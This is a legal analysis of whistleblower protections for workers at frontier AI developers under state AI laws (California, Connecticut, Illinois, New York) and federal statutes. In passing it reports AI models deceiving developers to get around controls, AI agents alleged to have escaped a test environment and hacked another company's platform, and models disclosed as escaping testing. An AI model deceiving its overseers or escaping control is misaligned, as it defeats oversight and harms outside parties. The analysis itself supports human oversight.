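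A large frontier developer must now write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every few months it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

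The duty to comply with the framework is the most useful of these for whistleblowers. The working group that advised California's governor on frontier AI had warned that releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy might not be illegal. It is now illegal for large frontier developers in California, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to have an outside test for biological-weapons capabilities done before each release, and managers skip the test to meet a launch date. The engineer who was repairing the database learns this from a colleague's message. He can report the skipped test to a supervisor or any government agency, and the general statute protects him if he has reasonable cause to believe it happened. He does not have to show that the model is dangerous, that anyone could die, or that safety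 is part of his job. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who are not covered employees.

Employees can also report a developer's failure to disclose an incident. A developer must tell the state when a model deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody was hurt, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An employee who knows that the company has kept such an incident from the state for more than 15 days has a violation to report.

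But the company writes its own framework, which limits how much protection workers get from it. California specifies the topics a framework must address and lets the company set the standards. If the company promises only to "consider" outside testing, the engineer has little to report when it skips the test. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If it removed the promise of an outside test before the launch, skipping the test would not breach the framework. The engineer could then report only the danger itself, and only if they were a covered employee and the danger met the catastrophic threshold.

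The rule on false statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue have no framework duty, so their workers can disclose unreported incidents and false statements about risk but not framework violations.

### The dispute over SB 53's scope

Legislators narrowed SB 53 on September 5, 2025, less than four weeks before it became law, to answer opponents' objections. They removed contractors from the definition of covered employee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this leaves outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) unprotected by the bill's whistleblower provisions. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, so fewer companies must run an anonymous channel. They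 excluded developers whose models fall below the computing-power threshold and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the law. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its transparency report must describe how far outside evaluators took part. Those evaluators may be the first people outside the company to discover a serious danger, and the company decides whether to hire them again. Legislators could have protected contractors from retaliation without requiring reporting channels for them, which would have avoided the extra cost that is the main argument for leaving them out.

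Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, found the provisions inadequate soon after the governor signed them, though she welcomed the secure channel, the protection for internal reports and the posted notices. Her criticism seems right at least about who can use the danger clause. People at an AI company can learn of a danger even if managing it is not their job, and the engineer with the database would not be protected for warning about a lawful release.

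Business groups thought the provisions went too far. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the floor vote, reproduces part of a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. The groups argued that the bill rewrote "already robust" protections for a single industry. They also argued that "specific and substantial danger" is too subjective because researchers can disagree about what counts as a risk, whereas laws that protect reports of illegal conduct give everyone a clear line.

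They have a point about clarity, which matters to workers as well as companies. An employee deciding whether to speak up can't easily predict what a judge will call "specific" or "substantial." But the laws covering New York, Illinois and the federal civil service already use almost the same words. The letter's claim that existing law was sufficient is weaker, because neither law it cited would have covered LawAI's tester. California's protection for reports of unsafe working conditions concerns employees' own safety, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act concerns fraud rather than danger to the public.

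The groups also objected to thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks and that the state may need more legislation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill and praised its whistleblower protections and its lighter treatment of smaller companies.

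### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut protects whistleblowers at frontier developers in one section of SB 5 (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, 2026). The law has 39 sections, on subjects that include chatbots, hiring software and social media, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

For ordinary employees, the section refers to the state's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of violations to public bodies. For covered employees, it also protects reports, made with reasonable cause, of a specific and substantial danger due to a catastrophic risk. This protection extends to internal reports, which the general statute does not cover. By January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must also have an anonymous reporting channel like California's, but they must give the reporter "reasonable" updates instead of monthly ones.

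The danger clause is narrower than California's because Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out models that evade human control. A version that the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) considered in April still included them. Under the final act, an employee whose job is to study loss of control is still a covered employee, but a finding that the model could escape its developer's control is not enough to protect her report. She has to connect that finding to a weapon, a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

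Connecticut's ban on retaliation may also be narrower than California's. California forbids a developer to retaliate, while Connecticut forbids it to make or enforce a "rule, regulation, policy or contract" that allows retaliation. Read literally, Connecticut's wording might not cover a manager who fires one employee without a policy behind the decision. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an analysis of the bill as amended in the state senate, describes the bill as prohibiting retaliation itself, which is probably what legislators intended. A court would have to decide whether to follow that apparent purpose or the literal wording.

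Enforcement is also weak. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. He can also ask a court for an injunction, which might do more. The employee herself cannot sue under the section. If she reported a violation to a public body, she can sue under the general statute within its 90-day limit. If she reported only a danger, she must rely on the attorney general or try the state's employee free-speech statute.

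The Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA), the state's main business lobby, objected to adding AI-specific mandates to existing employee protections, including protections for workers who raise public safety concerns. CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* also says the group worked with lawmakers to limit the provisions' scope. The objection is largely correct for reports of violations, because SB 5 mostly repeats the general statute. It is much less convincing for reports of danger, because the general statute does not protect them and the free-speech statute offers only an uncertain claim.

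Unlike California, Connecticut does not require frontier developers to write safety frameworks, so their staff have fewer possible violations of SB 5 to report. The law does set rules for chatbot companies of any size. From January 1, 2027, anyone who operates an AI companion, a chatbot that can keep up a relationship with a user, must have a protocol for detecting users at risk of suicide or self-harm and referring them to help. An employee who tells a public body that her company has no such protocol would be reporting a violation of state law. SB 5's consumer provisions may therefore help a worker worried about harm to individual users more than its whistleblower section does.

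### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in 2026, and Capitol News Illinois reported that its drafters had modeled it on the California and New York laws. Its internal reporting channel is almost identical to California's, down to the monthly updates, although a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), lists "enhanced internal whistleblower reporting obligations" among the law's distinctive features. The more important differences from California's law are in who can receive a report and how a worker can enforce her rights.

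Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects covered employees on nearly the same terms as SB 53. Unlike SB 53, it also protects disclosures to the state's emergency management agency, which receives incident reports. Covered employees can also use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

But Section 20 does not provide for legal fees or temporary court orders, and it has no rule about proof. Another section bars private lawsuits for violations of the act, and retaliation is not among the violations that carry civil penalties. An employee fired in retaliation must therefore sue under the Illinois Whistleblower Act, the state's general whistleblower statute.

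That is less of a loss than it sounds, because Illinois expressly left its Whistleblower Act in place. The Act protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger in good faith, with no minimum number of deaths and no requirement that safety be part of her job. LawAI's tester would do better to rely on it than on the AI-specific danger clause in Section 20, which is narrower.

SB 315 also amended the Whistleblower Act. New subsection 15(e) bars retaliation against employees who disclose "in good faith any violation" of the new AI law, or who threaten to do so. It applies to all employees the Act covers, including some contractors. Unlike the Act's main provisions, it does not specify who must receive the disclosure. An employee could therefore argue that 15(e) protects a disclosure to anyone, including a journalist. If courts agree, Illinois would protect public disclosures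 that California and New York do not.

Relying on this reading is risky until a court adopts it. An employer could argue that legislators meant the new subsection to work within the existing reporting routes. It could also argue that subsection 15(e) requires an actual violation, because it protects the good-faith disclosure of a "violation", while elsewhere the section protects an employee who has a "good faith belief" that the employer is breaking the law. A report to the attorney general or a supervisor would be safer on both points, because the older subsections would also apply.

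Illinois workers will also have to wait for one of the most useful grounds for a report, because the duty to write and comply with a safety framework begins on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law. During 2027, they can report false statements about catastrophic risk, missing transparency reports, and critical safety incidents that a developer fails to report within 72 hours, but a developer that breaks its own framework will not yet violate the act.

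Large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. These auditors are not covered employees, but they depend less on whistleblower protection than other contractors do. Their report must describe any material departures from the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy. The developer also cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

The act's confidentiality provision appears to cite the wrong section. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20, and Section 30 is a general clause about other legal duties. A court would probably read the exemption as legislators seem to have meant it. Until the legislature corrects the number, though, a worker can be less certain than one in California that her employer or a journalist could not obtain her report.

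### How New York's RAISE Act lost its whistleblower provisions

As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE Act) included a section headed "Protections, rights and obligations of employees." According to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, the bill would have protected workers who told their employer or the attorney general about activities they had reasonable cause to believe posed a "substantial risk of critical harm." Retaliation could have cost a developer up to $10,000 per violation for each employee.

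MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that an amendment removed the bill's whistleblower protections, which would have covered contractors as well as employees, before the extensive changes that Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on. People often attribute the removal to Hochul because she required those changes before signing the bill.

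Legislators probably removed the section between print A of the bill and print B, which both houses passed in June 2025. In September 2025 the California Assembly committee still described the RAISE Act as protecting employees and contractors, but it cited print A and so was working from an out-of-date text.

Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after reaching an agreement to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced most of the text with rules based on SB 53 but did not include California's whistleblower chapter. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's legislative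 findings but omits the one that calls whistleblower protections a key instrument for transparency.

Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, explained the removal by saying his office believed that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the deleted section. He was largely right about what workers can report. Section 740 of the Labor Law covers dangers well below the level of a catastrophe, and it also protects former employees and individual contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

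The RAISE Act will make section 740 more useful. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer will break New York law if it does not follow its own framework, and any employee who reasonably believes it has done so can report it. The act does not let private citizens sue over breaches of its safety rules, but it preserves rights under existing law, so a worker can still bring a retaliation claim under section 740. The new office that will receive incident reports is part of a state agency, the Department of Financial Services, so it should count as a public body under section 740.

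Bores's reason does not explain all the protections New York workers lack. They have no right to an anonymous internal reporting channel and no AI-specific notice of what they can report. They also usually have to tell a supervisor before going to the government, whereas the deleted section would have protected reports to either the employer or the attorney general. A safety tester at a New York company is protected for reporting more kinds of danger than one in California, but she can more easily lose that protection by going to the government first.

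### Failed bills and a comparison

Other proposals have not become law. California's SB 1047 would have let employees report noncompliance to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Utah's HB 286, which combined safety plans with whistleblower protections, failed in 2026. An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, would have defined retaliation as anything that could dissuade a reasonable worker from making a protected report, a definition that SB 315 lacks.

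The table compares the four laws that passed. The New York column includes section 740 where workers have to rely on it.

| | California SB 53 | Connecticut SB 5 | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Covered employees | Covered employees | Covered employees; all employees under the general statute | No one under the act; employees, former employees and individual contractors under section 740 |
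| How serious the danger must be | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk, without the loss-of-control route | Catastrophic risk; substantial and specific danger under the general statute | Substantial and specific danger, under section 740 |
| Recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered employees who can investigate | None listed for danger; public bodies for violations | As in California, plus the state emergency agency; none listed in subsection 15(e) | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after telling a supervisor |
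| Anonymous internal channel | Large developers, with monthly updates | Large developers by January 1, 2027, with reasonable updates | Large developers, with monthly updates | Not required |
| Notice of rights under the AI law | To covered employees | To covered employees | To covered employees | Not required |
| Is breaking the company's own framework a violation? | Yes, for large developers | No framework duty | Yes, for large developers from January 1, 2028 | Yes, for large developers |
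| Main remedy for retaliation | Worker's lawsuit, with legal fees and temporary court orders | Attorney general's action, with penalties up to $1,000; worker's lawsuit under the general statute for reports of violations | Worker's lawsuit under the general statute | Worker's lawsuit under section 740 |

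## Which existing federal laws protect AI workers, and at which employers?

Federal protection for AI workers depends mainly on what kind of employer they have and what they report. Employees of publicly traded companies are protected when they report fraud, and employees of federal contractors are also protected when they report serious dangers. An engineer at a private company with no government work has little federal protection unless she reports evidence of securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

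### Sarbanes-Oxley and public companies

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report fraud. Congress wrote it after the collapse of Enron, which had often fired employees for trying to report misconduct internally, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024).

The statutory text published by the Labor Department, *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, applies to any company that has registered a class of securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. It also applies to subsidiaries and affiliates whose finances appear in the company's consolidated accounts. The second clause often matters for AI researchers, because their legal employer may not be the listed company. For example, a November 2026 lawsuit against five AI developers, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint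 for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names Google LLC, whose parent Alphabet is the listed company, and two companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

The employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a violation of an SEC rule, or a violation of a federal law on fraud against shareholders. Bloomberg Government's summary for AI workers leaves out mail, wire and bank fraud. Wire fraud could be the most useful of these, since it covers schemes to get money by lying over the phone or the internet. A developer that sold a chatbot to hospitals by citing invented test results might commit wire fraud even if no shareholder lost anything. The Labor Department's review board held in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011) that a report of mail or wire fraud need not involve shareholders, although some courts have read the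 statute more narrowly.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects a report only if it goes to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, to Congress, or to a supervisor or colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to state officials, so an employee who calls the California attorney general's hotline may be protected under SB 53 but not under Sarbanes-Oxley, unless she also tells her manager or a federal agency. Reports to journalists are not covered either. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors who had taken their concerns to a Seattle newspaper.

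Contractors have better protection under section 806 than under the state AI laws. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held six to three that section 806 also covers employees of a public company's private contractors and subcontractors (SCOTUSblog). (This Lawson worked for a company that served Fidelity's mutual funds and is not the California paint salesman.) If a listed AI developer hires a small firm to attack its models, and one of the firm's testers reports that the developer is lying to investors about the results, the firm cannot legally fire her for it. The decision probably does not protect a tester who reports that her own firm pads its bills. A federal court in Pennsylvania rejected a claim of that kind in *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014).

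A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, counted from the retaliation or from when she learned of it. If the Labor Department has not made a final decision within another 180 days, she can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. She can win her job back with the same seniority, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. The statute also preserves her rights under state law, so she can bring a state claim as well.

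### How much the report has to matter

Section 806 uses the same two-step test as California. The worker must first show that her report was a contributing factor in the punishment. *Murray* settled one dispute about this test and left another open.

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports were independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew them, and the supervisor told him to write "what the business line wanted". Soon afterwards the supervisor recommended removing him, despite a very strong performance review a few months earlier, and UBS fired him in February 2012. The bank attributed the firing to market conditions and a $2 billion trading loss.

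A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial court had not required him to prove "retaliatory intent". In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that a whistleblower must show that the employer treated him worse because of his report, but need not show that it was hostile to him. This should help AI workers, whose managers may sincerely regard a persistent critic as a poor fit for the team.

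Murray still lost his verdict on appeal. In its second opinion, reprinted in *Murray v UBS Securities Appendix* (2025), the appeals court faulted the trial judge for defining a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The court held that the report must "actually cause or help cause" the firing and that merely influencing it is not enough, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Murray lost an award of $903,300 and $1.77 million for his legal bills. Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in November 2025, more than thirteen years after UBS fired him.

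Location therefore still matters a little under this federal law. The stricter definition binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. *Murray v UBS Securities Petition* (2025), Murray's request to the Supreme Court, says eight other federal appeals courts have adopted the looser one. That count comes from one side of the case, but the courts do disagree, and an AI worker in New York may lose a close case that she would have won elsewhere.

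### What changes when an AI company goes public

Google and Meta employees have had Sarbanes-Oxley protection for years because Meta and Google's parent company are publicly listed. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, began trading on June 12, 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth*). Anthropic began trading on November 19.

The change is greatest for employees in Texas. SpaceX is a Texas corporation with its main offices in Starbase, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Texas courts do not protect private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. Before the listing, an xAI engineer in Texas had no state claim if the company fired her for telling her manager about fraud on investors, but she now has a federal claim.

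OpenAI remains outside section 806. It confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but a confidential draft does not register any securities, so it does not bring a company under the Act. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). On the day of Anthropic's debut, *Why OpenAI's IPO Is Likely Slipping Into 2027* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) was still discussing when OpenAI should list.

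An OpenAI employee could try to use *Lawson v. FMR* by arguing that OpenAI is a contractor of Microsoft, a public company that buys its technology. Her complaint would probably have to be about fraud connected with Microsoft, which would rule out most complaints about how OpenAI runs its laboratory.

The date of the retaliation probably determines whether the Act covers a newly listed company, because section 806 restricts what a company with registered securities may do. An Anthropic employee fired in October 2026 would have had no claim, but one who reported fraud that month and lost her job in December probably would have one.

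A company's stock market listing does not widen the range of reports that are protected. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, hundreds of AI agents escaped from their test environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's online platform, and OpenAI did not notice for days. Even at a publicly traded company, an employee who reported such an escape to her manager would not automatically be protected, because unauthorised access to computers is not one of the frauds the law lists. She would need to connect the escape to a false statement that someone relied on when paying money.

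### Dodd-Frank and reports to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 can protect workers at OpenAI and other private companies. Its anti-retaliation provision applies to any employer, and private companies also sell securities when they raise money from investors or give shares to staff. In 2018, the SEC charged the blood-testing company Theranos, which never listed its shares, with fraud.

Dodd-Frank protects workers from retaliation only if they report to the SEC. Paul Somers accused a supervisor at Digital Realty Trust, a real estate company, of illegally removing internal controls, according to Courthouse News. He told management but not the SEC, and the company fired him. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. Sarbanes-Oxley covers internal reports, but Somers missed its 180-day deadline,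 according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank*.

The Court was not very worried that its ruling would discourage people from going to the SEC after complaining internally. It noted that 80 percent of the whistleblowers who had received SEC awards had first reported within their companies. That figure covers only people who went to the SEC, so it can't show how many others complained to a manager, lost their jobs and never went to the SEC.

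SEC rules now protect a worker from retaliation only if she reported to the SEC in writing before it happened. A worker at a private AI company who suspects fraud on investors is therefore safer writing to the SEC before, or at the same time as, she tells her manager. New York's law, by contrast, usually requires her to tell her employer first. If the company retaliates, she can sue directly in federal court, usually within six years, and win double her lost pay. In large cases, she can also receive a share of the money the SEC collects. An SEC rule against agreements that silence whistleblowers also applies to private companies, and lawyers for OpenAI staff relied on it in 2024.

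### When a false claim about safety is securities fraud

Both laws help an AI safety worker only if she can connect a danger to fraud. The usual connection, according to Broad-Cavanagh, is that a company might materially misrepresent to investors how safe or advanced its model is.

Securities fraud requires a false or misleading statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly in connection with the sale of securities, about something that would matter to a reasonable investor. Suppose a listed developer publishes a report stating that an outside laboratory tested its new model and found that it gave no help with biological weapons, but an engineer knows that the laboratory never received the model. The statement could well matter to investors, because a disaster or a government ban would hurt the share price. The engineer needs reasonable grounds for believing that the company committed fraud,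 but she does not have to prove it.

LawAI's tester has no such case if her company has said nothing false, because danger alone is not fraud. An employee must also explain why the falsehood would matter to investors. In *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014), a fire-safety engineer had told his superiors that a colleague was approving building designs without proper review. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his Sarbanes-Oxley claim because he had not plausibly explained how this amounted to fraud on shareholders. The court did not accept that every safety failure at a public company also deceives its investors.

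Companies can weaken such claims by disclosing risks in advance. An employee who reports that Anthropic's models are dangerous, for example, is repeating what the company has already told its shareholders. In its IPO filing, Anthropic devoted 90 pages to risk and told investors that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*, 2026) and disclosed that models had escaped testing (Almazora, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, 2026).

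A company that discloses a risk can still mislead investors if it describes the risk as a mere possibility after it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet because it said in quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed, after Google had found a flaw that exposed users' private data. An employee who knows that her company has hidden a serious incident while warning investors that such incidents "could" occur has a much better claim than one who objects to the general level of risk.

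Vague claims are another obstacle. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), published the day before the listing, promotes a statement criticizing the gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct. Courts often treat words like "safe" and "responsible" as opinion or advertising, which cannot easily be false. An employee who sent her manager the same criticism would have a weak claim to protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. Her claim would be stronger if she quoted a specific sentence from a filing or safety report and gave the facts that make it untrue.

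### Federal contractors

Two statutes for federal contractors come closest to a federal law that protects AI workers who report dangers. Section 4701 of title 10 of the United States Code covers contracts and grants from the Defense Department and NASA, and section 4712 of title 41 covers those from most other agencies. Both protect an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Neither requires a violation of law, a minimum number of deaths, or a job in safety. Both also protect reports of gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, and violations of law related to the contract or grant.

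If LawAI's tester worked for a company that supplied the dangerous model to a federal agency, she would have a plausible federal claim wherever in the US she worked. So would the researcher in Atlanta, whose state gives her almost no protection.

The contractor statutes are less clear about how closely the danger must relate to the contract. The 2009 stimulus law expressly required a connection with the stimulus money. The contractor statutes require a connection with the contract for mismanagement and legal violations, but not for danger, which section 4701 lists separately. Read literally, they protect a contractor's employee who reports a danger in a product that the government has never bought. An employer would argue that Congress was legislating about public contracts and did not mean to regulate everything a contractor does. A worker is safer if the danger concerns a model or service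 that an agency uses.

She can report to Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the officials who manage the contract, law enforcement, a court, or someone at the company responsible for handling misconduct. If the company retaliates, she has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. She can sue in federal court if the agency denies relief or does not act within 210 days. The same two-step test of proof applies. Both statutes exclude reports about the activities of intelligence agencies, which could leave out some of the most sensitive AI work.

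All four developers in the table below have done business with the government. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. But federal work can end quickly. In early 2026 the department fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models, and the government moved to stop using them. So an Anthropic employee would have to establish which federal contracts or subcontracts the company held at the relevant time.

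| Employer | Sarbanes-Oxley | Federal work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since November 19, 2026 | Defense award in 2025; dispute with the government since early 2026 |
| Google | Yes, through Alphabet | Defense award in 2025; other contracts through Google Public Sector |
| OpenAI | No, still private | Defense award in 2025, through OpenAI Public Sector LLC |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Yes, since June 12, 2026 | Launch contracts with NASA and the Defense Department; xAI's defense award in 2025 |

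Two technicalities could defeat a claim. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the contractor statutes have no clause covering subsidiaries and affiliates, and developers often sign government deals through a separate company. A researcher employed by another part of OpenAI might have to show that her employer is a subcontractor of OpenAI Public Sector. OpenAI's defense award was also an "other transaction agreement", an arrangement outside the normal rules for government purchasing, and the company could argue that this is not a "contract" under the statute.

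The False Claims Act also protects workers who try to stop their company from lying to a federal agency to get paid, for example by faking the safety tests that a contract requires. It covers employees of any company, publicly traded or private.

### Workplace-safety law

The Occupational Safety and Health Act covers nearly every private employer, and LawAI lists it among the federal laws that protect some whistleblowers. It gives most AI safety staff little protection because, like California's rule on unsafe working conditions, it addresses hazards to workers on the job, not dangers to the public.

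The remedy is also weak. A worker has only 30 days to complain to OSHA. She cannot sue under the Act herself, so her federal claim ends if the Labor Department decides not to take her employer to court.

### Staff outside the United States

American whistleblower laws mostly do not cover researchers whom the large developers employ in London, Zurich, Toronto and other cities abroad. Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, courts do not apply a statute to conduct outside the territory of the legislature that passed it unless the statute provides for this. Section 806 does not specify whether it applies abroad.

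Christopher Garvey, an American lawyer, worked for a Morgan Stanley subsidiary in Hong Kong and alleged that the bank punished him for reporting violations of American law. In *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect him. His American citizenship and his employer's American parent made no difference, because the statute regulates the employment relationship and his was in Hong Kong.

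Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank do not protect workers abroad just because they work remotely for American customers. Tayo Daramola lived in Montreal and worked for the Canadian subsidiary of the American software company Oracle, on projects for colleges in the United States. He reported what he believed was a fraud on those colleges, including to the SEC. In *Daramola v. Oracle America* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that neither law applied to him.

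A Google DeepMind researcher based in London would face the same problem, even though Alphabet's shares trade in New York. She would normally have to rely on British employment law. The SEC still accepts reports from people abroad and has paid some of them large awards. The researcher could receive an award for exposing a fraud on American investors but have no claim under either statute if the company fired her for it.

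## Whose law applies when worker and company are in different states?

The law of the state where an employee works usually governs her whistleblower claim. The location of the company's headquarters matters much less, and its state of incorporation hardly matters. The law is least certain when executives in California fire someone who works outside the state, as could happen to remote staff of the San Francisco developers.

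A court may have to decide whether a statute covers the employer, whether it covers the worker, and which state's law prevails if two could apply. These questions are separate from jurisdiction, which is the court's power to hear the case. In *Hill v. Gergun Transportation Inc* (2024), for example, the Eastern District of California held that it had jurisdiction over an employer that had objected, then went through the worker's California claims, letting some proceed and dismissing others.

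### Which employers the AI laws cover

The state AI laws differ in how they define the companies they cover. Connecticut's SB 5 applies to a frontier developer "doing business in Connecticut", according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). New York's RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part in New York". California's SB 53 has no such limit, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Starting January 1, 2027, a large developer will need to file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in Illinois, according to METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act covers businesses with at least one employee in the state.

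These differences rarely matter for the best-known developers, which sell to customers in every state, but they could for a laboratory that has no product. Suppose a company in Texas trains a frontier model only for its own research and has no staff or customers in Connecticut or New York. It could fall outside both states' laws but within the wording of SB 53. If it hired an engineer who worked on the model from her home in Brooklyn, New York could argue that the company was developing the model "in part" there.

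A law can cover a company without protecting everyone who works for it. For example, a developer may do business in Connecticut but have no employees there. Gluck points out that Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint beyond California's borders. Other states can copy the law, but it does not necessarily govern workplaces in those states.

### How far California's employment laws reach

Courts normally presume that a state legislature intends its statutes to apply only inside the state. This is the state version of the presumption against extraterritoriality, which keeps most American whistleblower laws from protecting staff in London or Hong Kong. Justice Kruger explained in *Ward v. United Airlines, Inc.* (2020) that courts presume this because legislatures usually have local concerns in mind and because the presumption avoids accidental conflicts with other governments. California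 courts also presume that a state statute applies to conduct anywhere within California.

Neither presumption settles a remote worker's case, because some of the events happened in each state. California's Supreme Court asks which connections to California are enough for the particular statute to apply. It looks at the statute's wording, purpose and history, and the answer can differ from one employment law to the next.

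The court took this approach in *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011), which involved software instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona and sometimes travelled to California to train Oracle's customers. It held that California's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they worked in California. But it declined to assume that other rules, such as those on pay stubs and vacation time, would apply to visitors in the same way.

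In *Ward*, United Airlines pilots and flight attendants who lived in California sought pay statements that met the state's requirements. They did most of their work in the air outside California, and United was incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in Illinois. The court held that they were entitled to these statements only if California was their principal place of work. An employee meets this test by working in California most of the time or, if she does not work mainly in any one state, by doing some work in California and having her base there. Where she lives and where the company is located do not matter.

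The court gave the example of a business in Stateline, Nevada, whose employee chooses to live just across the border in South Lake Tahoe, California, and said that Nevada's law on pay statements should apply to her. Similar reasoning could apply to a safety researcher who lives in California and commutes to a laboratory in Nevada. However, the court limited its holding to pay statements and warned that minimum wage, equal pay and harassment laws might work differently.

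Kruger's opinion in *Oman v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.* (2020), issued the same day, concerned an airline based in Georgia. Flight attendants based in California were entitled to California pay statements "regardless of where their employer resides", but those who only stopped there briefly were not. The court observed that any other rule would encourage companies to move their offices out of the state to avoid California law.

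### The Saberin decision on remote work

*Does California Employment Law Follow Workers Across State Lines?* (2026), a survey by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes California's newest decision. Pejman Saberin worked remotely from Utah for Alation, a California software company, and his supervisor worked from Washington. Alation fired him after police in Florida arrested him in October 2023. He sued under two California statutes that restrict employers' use of arrest records. On July 30, 2026, a California appeal court held that neither statute protected him.

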